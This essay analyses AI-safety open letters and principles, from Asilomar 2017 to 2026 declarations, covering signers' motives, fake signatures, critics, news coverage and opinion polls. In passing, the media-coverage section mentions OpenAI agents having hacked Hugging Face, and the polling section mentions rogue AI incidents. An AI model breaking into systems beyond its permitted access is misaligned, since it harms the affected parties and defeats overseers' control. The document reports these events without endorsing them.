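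Principle 19 says that, in the absence of consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concluded that we should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, which is itself a strong assumption. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle but said it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Both men signed, but an official who quoted principle 19 in support of a programme on superintelligence would have Yampolskiy's backing and probably not Weld's.

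Some principles also have titles that are stronger than their text. Under "Race Avoidance" in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Two companies could comply while still racing at full speed. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself, but doesn't name any. Norms this vague are easy to endorse, and California's legislature did so unanimously in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

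### What researchers made of AI principles

Asilomar was one of many efforts to write AI principles. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of these documents at Harvard, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020) that companies, governments and advocacy groups were then publishing principles "hot and heavy". Her main takeaway was how much the documents converged on general themes.

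Other researchers found that the convergence was shallow. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, compared 84 documents and found five recurring themes: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the shared words meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For example, two organisations can both endorse transparency even if one means publishing source code and the other means telling customers they are talking to a machine.

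In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt explained why this matters by comparing AI with medicine, where broad ethical principles have worked reasonably well. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and regulators and courts that can punish them. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers had none of these, and that agreement on principles could hide deep political disagreement. Luke Munn was harsher in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless, toothless, and isolated within an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics.

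Only the first of Munn's three complaints is about wording, and better wording wouldn't fix the other two. The labs ignored the pause letter even though its demand was specific. A precise demand makes it easier to tell whether it has been met, but doesn't give anyone a reason to comply.

These studies all predate ChatGPT, and the guidelines they cover are mostly about fairness and privacy rather than extinction. Vague norms can be defended as a first step towards precise ones. Elizabeth Seger (2022) defended principles differently in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, conceding that they were a poor starting point for writing rules. She thought their main value lay in slowly changing the culture of the people who build AI. That benefit is plausible but would be very hard to measure.

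Advocates can also quote vague principles later, when they want something specific. FLI did this twice in the pause letter. It cited Asilomar principle 20, on planning for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and wrote that this planning was not happening. It also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of computing power. FLI replied, "That point is now". OpenAI had committed to very little, and quoting its words didn't make it pause, but doing so did make it harder for the company to dismiss the idea as absurd.

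Another way to get more precise text is to pick a narrower subject and ask fewer people to approve it. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of principles produced at the same conference grounds. More than 100 experts deliberated, but the conference's secretariat adopted the text, so the drafters didn't need 90% of participants to agree on every line. As a result, they can't claim the experts' endorsement the way FLI could in 2017.

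### From 2017 to 2026

Comparing the Pro-Human AI Declaration with the Asilomar Principles is a good test of whether vague norms become precise, because FLI organised both and the two lists overlap. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, said the declaration was not an attempt to redo Asilomar, but some of the wording carried over.

| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
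|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions to AI | Humans choose how and whether to do it | The same, almost word for word |
| Personal data | A right to access, manage and control it | A right to access, correct and delete it, including from training data and from inferences about the person |
| Harm caused by an AI system | It should be possible to find out why it happened | It should also be possible to find out who is responsible |
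| AI that improves or copies itself | Strict safety and control measures | Nobody may design it |
| Superintelligence | Only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |

Four of these five became stricter. By the count in the first table, the share of principles that specify a concrete action also rose, from about one in eight to about two in five. The additions include an off-switch for powerful systems, a refusal of legal personhood for AI, and pre-release tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Much of the rest is as vague as anything from 2017. For example, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for AI that is "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests", which nobody could audit.

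Nine years of argument may have sharpened vague norms, but FLI also changed whom it invited. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the Asilomar Principles. For the declaration, FLI gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans and invited nobody from the industry. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, quotes FLI's Emilia Javorsky, who called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that corporate interests dominated other events because of their size and money.

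The guest list probably explains more of the difference. Most of the stricter items would cost AI companies money or restrict what they can do, and their executives would probably not vote for criminal penalties for executives. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular item, which is above the Asilomar cut-off. So specific wording doesn't necessarily reduce support, but it does when the people who would have to comply are asked to agree. The drafters in New Orleans avoided that problem by leaving those people out, and no frontier developer is among the organisations that endorsed the result.

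### Allies who agree on a sentence

Guests at the New Orleans meeting didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly they agreed, for example, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to AI.

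Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped to draft the declaration, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, and that they would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some of her usual opponents joined it. Politicians can much more easily dismiss a demand from the other party's donors than one that their own voters' pastors also support. Weingarten saw the text as the beginning of that effort, saying "you start with a statement of principles".

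Brevity can also help, because opponents may use specific demands against advocates for years. The CAIS sentence proposed no policy for them to attack. Zvi declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they must all have wanted that particular pause.

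People can also be surprisingly picky about wording. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement that circulated among safety researchers, some of whom declined to sign even though they agreed with the view it expressed. A contributor there defended the ambiguity of "some form of global ban or pause" as informative because the phrase allows for both an indefinite pause and a temporary ban. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, would have written the Superintelligence Statement differently, according to Zvi, but signed it rather than quarrel over small differences.

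Vague principles become a problem when they have to be turned into law. Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the businessman Richard Branson all endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which says AI's economic benefits should be "shared broadly". They would probably disagree about whether to do that through taxes, wages or share ownership. Another signatory, Project Liberty Institute, noted beside its name that some provisions on legal liability and competition "will need elaboration". The declaration allows for such reservations, since signatories agree only with "the spirit of" its principles.

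People who would not sign the same statement can still agree on policy. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the dispute that followed the pause letter between researchers worried about present harms, such as discrimination, and those worried about losing control of future systems. The two groups disagree about how likely rogue AI is, and therefore about urgency, funding and which regulations are proportionate. Yet both want robust regulation and support many of the same policy proposals. A coalition built around those proposals might have included people who would never sign a statement about extinction.

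The Superintelligence Statement set off the most direct argument about whether vagueness is acceptable. Ball thought any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. A real prohibition would therefore need a global body, and he feared how that body would use its power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first declare what they want, so that others know they care, and work out specific plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, another of FLI's founders, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

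Tegmark is right that a movement can object to something without a finished law, but Ball has identified a real gap in what the signatures show. Defining "child" was unlikely to make many opponents of child labour change sides, but someone who signed because superintelligence sounds dangerous might well change her mind on learning that the prohibition required international inspectors in every large data centre. Researchers have since worked out in detail a possible international agreement to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Few of the statement's signers can have had anything so detailed in mind.

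The exchange also produced some evidence that softer wording can backfire. Ball said that he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by the condition that someone must first prove superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and imagined that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet, but if Ball was right, the drafters gained an opponent by weakening their demand.

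## Interviews with signatories and checks of the signature lists

Researchers who signed the Asilomar Principles understood them in very different ways, so a text's wording is an unreliable guide to its signers' views. The evidence about the pause letter is more direct, because two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of its early signers why they had signed.

### What signers told the students

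For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the students Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signers in person or remotely. These signers included active researchers, law professors, chief executives, and retired academics who had worked on AI for decades.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Some liked the idea of a pause. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, thought that slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. But few agreed with most of the letter, and one anonymous signer "didn't read it all". Others signed despite clear reservations.

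| Signer | Reservation | Reason for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi, computer scientist | "Disagreed with almost every line" | Tech leaders were saying publicly for the first time that AI is too important to leave to the free market |
| Ricardo Baeza-Yates, AI researcher | Wrong request, for the wrong reasons | The main signatories could give it public impact |
| Alessandro Perilli, chief executive | Neither expected nor hoped for a pause | No other way to get so much attention from the media and regulators |
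| Alan Winfield, robot ethicist | A thousand signatures won't make a difference | Regulators will, and they need to hear about the risks |

The signers hoped to influence developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed the companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, didn't think the companies wanted to destroy the world, but he doubted they trusted each other enough to pause. Perilli thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI wouldn't let some ethicists get in the way.

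Hopes for regulators were also mixed. Phillip Isola of MIT was pleased by how quickly the US government was moving, but thought it would "probably mess it up". James Koppel, whose main worry is extinction, would have done a lot to convince even one more person to take AI risks seriously.

The signers also disagreed about what was wrong with AI. Koppel thought nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance they would wipe out humanity. Vardi said "Doomsday is not upon us" and worried about phishing and economic polarisation. Winfield was angry about how companies treat the low-paid workers who moderate online content. Perilli feared that the whole world would use an AI shaped by a few people from one background, yet he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that governments shouldn't leave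 it entirely to the market.

### Careless or deliberate?

One reading of these interviews is that signing took little effort and the public wrongly assumed that signers believed AI could cause extinction. The signer who hadn't finished the letter fits this reading well. Another is that signers deliberately endorsed the letter's general direction rather than its exact wording. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that you obviously don't agree with everything in a document like this, so "you weigh it up".

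The second reading fits most of the people quoted better. Vardi and Baeza-Yates must have read the letter closely to object to so much of it, and both could explain why signing was still worth it. But a reader couldn't have learned their objections or reasons from the list of signatures. She would usually have been wrong to assume that these signers feared extinction, but right to assume that they all wanted AI companies to be more careful and governments to get involved. None of this applies to the CAIS statement, which is only about extinction.

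The signers' low expectations could partly be hindsight. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that no lab would pause, and people rarely like to admit having hoped for something that failed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he hadn't expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models either, though in the week of publication FLI had called a pause for coordination its "central hope". Both can be true, since people often hope for things they don't expect. Doubts about the pause were also common from the start. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the benefit would come from a headline about industry leaders agreeing, not from an actual pause.

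The study has other limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, it wasn't peer reviewed, and they admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Someone who signed without thinking is probably less willing to spend half an hour discussing it, so careless signing may be more common than the study suggests. FLI had also personally invited many of the early signers, who may differ from the thousands who later found the web form. The students interviewed only one person who hadn't signed, a retired Microsoft executive, so they couldn't test whether signers were more worried than their colleagues.

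### False names

Some signatures on the pause letter were fake. Before FLI had officially released the letter, the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list. Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that FLI's Anthony Aguirre said both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by that of the rapper Ja Rule. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two more false signers, Yann LeCun of Meta and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelt "People's Republic".

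The Future of Life Institute explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that people had maliciously added names. It kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until it could catch up on checking them, and said that it had directly verified the names near the top. Several people who work in AI still told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names, and that the list was "basically impossible to vet".

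FLI could have avoided most of this by checking names before publishing them. On LessWrong, someone who had helped run an earlier petition said that its two organisers read every name before adding it and investigated any that seemed doubtful. The same person estimated that checking emails would delay famous signers by 6 to 48 hours. FLI instead published names automatically and deleted the fakes as it noticed them, by which time people had already seen them. Because anyone could enter any name, an unchecked name was not evidence of that person's opinion. LeCun's case was especially bad because anyone who believed the list would have thought he held the opposite view of extinction risk.

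The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since adopted stricter rules. It says that every published signature now goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly confirmed the signature. The label adds assurance because an email check shows only that someone controls an address, not that they are who they claim to be.

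Anonymous signatures, such as those on Pacing the Frontier, protect people who fear their employers, but outsiders have to trust the organisers' checks.

### Why the totals differ

The number of signatures on the pause letter was unclear from the first week. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. On a page first published the same day, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which adds up to far more. Both figures may be right, since FLI was collecting names that it didn't display and kept updating the page. The number of chief executives is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who runs a one-person company can use the title.

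The later totals differ even more. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months. The Guardian reported more than 30,000 that September, and the Future of Life Institute's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. A signature count shouldn't fall by 18,000 unless people are counting different things. The higher figure probably includes everyone who filled in the form, and the lower one only the names that the institute published after checking them. If so, duplicates and unanswered confirmation emails would account for some of the gap, so it wouldn't mean that more than a third of the submissions were fake. Struckman and Kupiec don't give a source for their number, so "over 30,000" is the safer figure.

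### Why people refused

Some of the strongest objections came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to that claim listed a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They argued that the harms from AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They weren't surprised by FLI's position, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed.

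Some researchers cited in the letter calling for an AI pause agreed with some of its recommendations, such as systems that help people distinguish real media from synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't help FLI here, because the four objected specifically to "human-competitive intelligence". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher in the footnote, had argued that present-day AI could already worsen dangers such as nuclear war, and she pointed out that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, whom FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

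The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed case against the FLI letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were three of the main risks, but thought that FLI had chosen the speculative version of each. They argued that propagandists already had tools for writing lies and struggled more to get people to see them, and that a more immediate danger was ordinary users trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool. On jobs, they worried less about machines replacing everyone than about companies using artists' work without paying for it. On safety, they worried about hackers getting personal data out of AI assistants.

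Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a pause would do nothing about systems already in use, and that exaggerating AI's power would give companies an excuse to keep their models secret. They wanted regulators to approach AI through product safety and consumer protection. They also thought containing AI was hopeless, since a GPT-3-class model could already run on a laptop. This last argument is weaker than the others, because FLI had asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. A commenter on LessWrong argued that training much larger models would be so expensive that mostly big companies would do it, and that governments can restrain those companies.

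Signers who shared these concerns didn't see them as a reason to refuse to sign. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, conceded in *The Open Letter Controversy* that the complaint about hype was legitimate, but argued that the systems companies were already releasing still needed to be reined in. The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive". Besides a pause, the letter asked for measures such as outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Critics such as Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, still thought that talk of hypothetical risks distracted from enforcement. Interviews with signers can't show whether these critics were right, because their claim is about readers.

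People's views on AI were therefore a surprisingly poor predictor of whether they signed. Winfield's anger about content moderators would have fitted easily into Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. A language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he hadn't signed because the real danger was models that seem more reliable than they are, which also worried several signers. Baeza-Yates signed the letter even though he thought its request and reasons were wrong, and the Stochastic Parrots authors condemned it despite agreeing with some of its recommendations. Signers and non-signers differed over what the letter would do once public and how much of a text one has to believe before signing it.

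Some people who feared advanced AI were strict about that second question. FLI wanted labs to use the pause to develop protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". One LessWrong commenter refused to sign because he didn't believe any such protocols existed. He worried that if companies later announced some and he objected, they could fairly ask why he had signed a letter implying that six months was enough to find them, and might stop trusting his public statements. Another commenter pointed out that FLI had asked for at least six months, and the refuser admitted he had misread it. His general worry still makes sense. Vardi could sign a text he mostly rejected because he saw it as a public signal, but anyone who wants his words taken literally can't do that very often.

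Others in the discussion expected the pause itself to backfire. One thought that OpenAI would lose six months of its lead, leaving several companies nearly level and less able to slow down later. Another feared that researchers who couldn't train larger models would look for cleverer methods instead, which he considered more dangerous. BCS, the British professional body for computing, by contrast, rejected the doomsday predictions in its own letter that July and said that the pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors" (Fortune, 2023).

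Some people who didn't sign the pause letter were still worried about AI. Altman and many other prominent people missing from that list signed the CAIS statement, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Pacing the Frontier tried to accommodate people who were worried but opposed an immediate pause. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, would have gone further himself, but he praised its drafters for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene now, and for not spelling out the full existential threat. Someone who rejects a pause today can sign such a letter without having to explain later that he didn't mean it.

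## News coverage and opinion polls after the letters

Most of the pause letter's signers wanted to draw attention and raise public concern, and never expected a pause, so any effect should be easiest to find in news coverage and opinion polls. Six months later, the letter's organisers thought it had worked. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) interviewed FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who said that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal was to make them feel safe asking whether to slow down. Since the letter, he said, the Senate had held hearings and the polls had changed, with two-thirds of Americans now wanting some kind of pause.

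The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the pause letter, credited it with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI" in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, the letter "helped normalize" voicing deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers. Neither FLI nor Hoffman was neutral, since FLI benefits from looking influential and a pause could have cost Hoffman's company money.

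News outlets were already covering AI and existential risk before the letter. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news archive for English-language articles on the subject and found over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017. It is harder to tell whether the letter increased coverage much.

### Counting articles

Researchers often use an interrupted time series to test whether an event changed something they measure repeatedly. They estimate the trend before the event, extend it past the event, and treat the difference between the extended trend and the actual figures as the effect. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on AI risk in week 1, and the count rises by 10 each week through week 12. Extending that trend gives 220 articles for week 13 and 230 for week 14. If a letter comes out in week 13 and newspapers publish 300 articles that week, its estimated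 effect is 80 extra articles. If they publish 230 in week 14, the effect lasted one week.

This method attributes everything unusual in week 13 to the letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the pause letter is dated 22 March, so either could explain a jump in coverage that month. Similarly, Altman's Senate testimony could explain a jump around the time of the CAIS statement, and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face could explain one around the time of Pacing the Frontier.

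Counting articles about ChatGPT that don't mention any danger can help a little to separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's. The release of GPT-4 should affect the number of these articles, but a letter about danger shouldn't affect it much. If the number of articles about risk rose much more, the letter would be a more likely cause, although GPT-4 may have frightened people by itself.

The published article counts are too coarse to separate events eight days apart. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives an average of 132 articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterwards, and Google searches followed the same pattern. Both 2023 letters came out in the later period, along with other events that could also have raised coverage. The rise began before either letter, since online news sites started covering ChatGPT heavily in January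 and February 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted Wall Street Journal articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term. They made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. These figures are annual, so they can't isolate the effect of the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Shen also built daily measures of different kinds of AI-risk news, and attributes the peaks in the misinformation measure mostly to government decisions, such as the EU's AI Act and US executive orders, and to companies' voluntary safety commitments. Open letters aren't among the main causes Shen lists, but a warning about extinction would probably not dominate a measure of misinformation news.

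Counts by type of risk are more useful because they bear on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks made up 6.7% of the North American total and 9.0% of the European one, while societal risks made up about half. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a similar pattern in Swedish newspapers. Articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, articles about long-term risks increased only modestly, and most articles made no argument about risk.

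So the letters didn't push present harms out of the news. But Allaham and his co-authors could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks of intense coverage. Prominence also matters. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* mentions TIME's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and readers may well remember that cover longer than a dozen articles about biased hiring software.

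What officials say is better evidence than article counts that a letter changed the agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the CAIS statement in a speech. Her wording is evidence of the statement's influence because the release of ChatGPT can explain only why she talked about AI.

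### The same questions, asked again

Polls can show a change in opinion only if pollsters ask the same question before and after. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". This is very close to what the letters warned about, but the pause letter was already out, so the poll can't serve as a baseline for it. The April results can be compared with those from November, almost six months after the CAIS statement, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question.

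Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a longer period but uses a broader question, about AI in daily life. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, reports how many people mentioned AI when asked to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century.

| Poll | What the figure measures | Results |
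|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Names AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (summer 2026) |

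Pew's measure of concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, then barely changed over the next three years. The letters may have contributed to the rise, but so may ChatGPT, and the Superintelligence Statement had no visible effect. YouGov's measure of concern fell after the CAIS statement. MarketingProfs reported a late 2024 result of 49% concern among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov later found that concern had risen again since March 2025.

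The Existential Risk Observatory's figure rose while YouGov's was falling. Both trends can occur together because people can think of a danger more readily without worrying about it more, and agenda-setting should affect what they think of first. But the Observatory surveyed only 300 people each time, so the rise from 7% to 12% amounts to about 15 people. Its author had the summer's rogue AI incidents and faster progress in mind, rather than letters, as possible causes of the latest jump.

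Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, ran the best-timed pair of polls, one before and one after Altman's testimony and the CAIS statement. In April 2023, and again on 2 and 3 June, it asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 71% to 68%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person from the April poll, where 50% would mean no change.

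It is usually hard to separate a letter's effect from the effects of other events around the same time, but that matters less here because opinion hardly changed. Unless something else that spring reassured people, the CAIS statement can't have made them much more worried within a few days. It could still have changed opinion slowly, or persuaded people who have more influence on policy than the average American.

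### Polls about the letters themselves

Pollsters also asked people directly about the letters. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023, telling them that some technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support the pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support across versions of its question, one of which mentioned more than a thousand signers. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference, but that can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov found 60% support even in a version that included an opposing statement.

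In June, Rethink Priorities showed the one-sentence CAIS statement to 2,407 adults and estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes these numbers to "the Pause letters", its label for both texts. Anyone relying on it would think that 59% of Americans backed a pause in research, but the CAIS statement doesn't mention a pause, and the figure for the pause was 51%.

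Agreement with that sentence also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same wording, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% did. Students at one university differ from voters in many ways, so this isn't evidence of a decline. Rethink Priorities had also found the most disagreement among 18-to-24-year-olds.

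People can agree with the CAIS statement without being very afraid of AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the most common was around 1%. In its April poll, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that people who rejected the statement often said other problems came first, and that 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

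FLI released its own poll with the Superintelligence Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Because the survey ended before the statement came out, it can't show the statement's effect. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and the 34% who wanted it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

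Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Most people had probably never thought about that before. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software as the three most popular approaches. The last two seem to conflict, since software companies don't need anything like a drug trial before they release a product, so some respondents were probably agreeing with anything that included the word "regulation".

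Tegmark then overstated the result. In the press release, Hardin quotes him saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95% is everyone else, including undecided people and the roughly 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, which are what produced the race.

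### A thousand signatures and one resignation

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic researcher, resigned and posted that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reported that the post got over 100 million views within days. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* later reported 172 million.

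Theory suggests that giving up a job is more convincing than signing a letter because it is a greater sacrifice. But two researchers had made the same sacrifice earlier and received much less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was due to timing. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and by September they had seen months of alarming AI news.

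He also suggests an availability cascade, the term Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon's account, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. The July letter may have made it easier for them to contradict their employer in public, since a thousand colleagues had already signed it. This would be the kind of legitimacy that Tegmark wanted in 2023, but nobody has shown that the three researchers would otherwise have kept quiet.

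Even this much attention had only a modest effect on opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The second figure was 36% in August, a difference within the usual margin of error. If one of the most widely read warnings about AI moved that figure by three points at most, it's not surprising that most letters have effects too small to detect.

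### Agreement is not a vote

Polls in September 2026 found a lot of support for slowing AI down, but the amount varied between polls. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. A week later, Politico's poll of 2,064 adults found 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Coxon resigned between the two polls, but that should have raised support if it had any effect. The difference probably comes from the wording, the samples and the share of Politico's respondents who didn't know.

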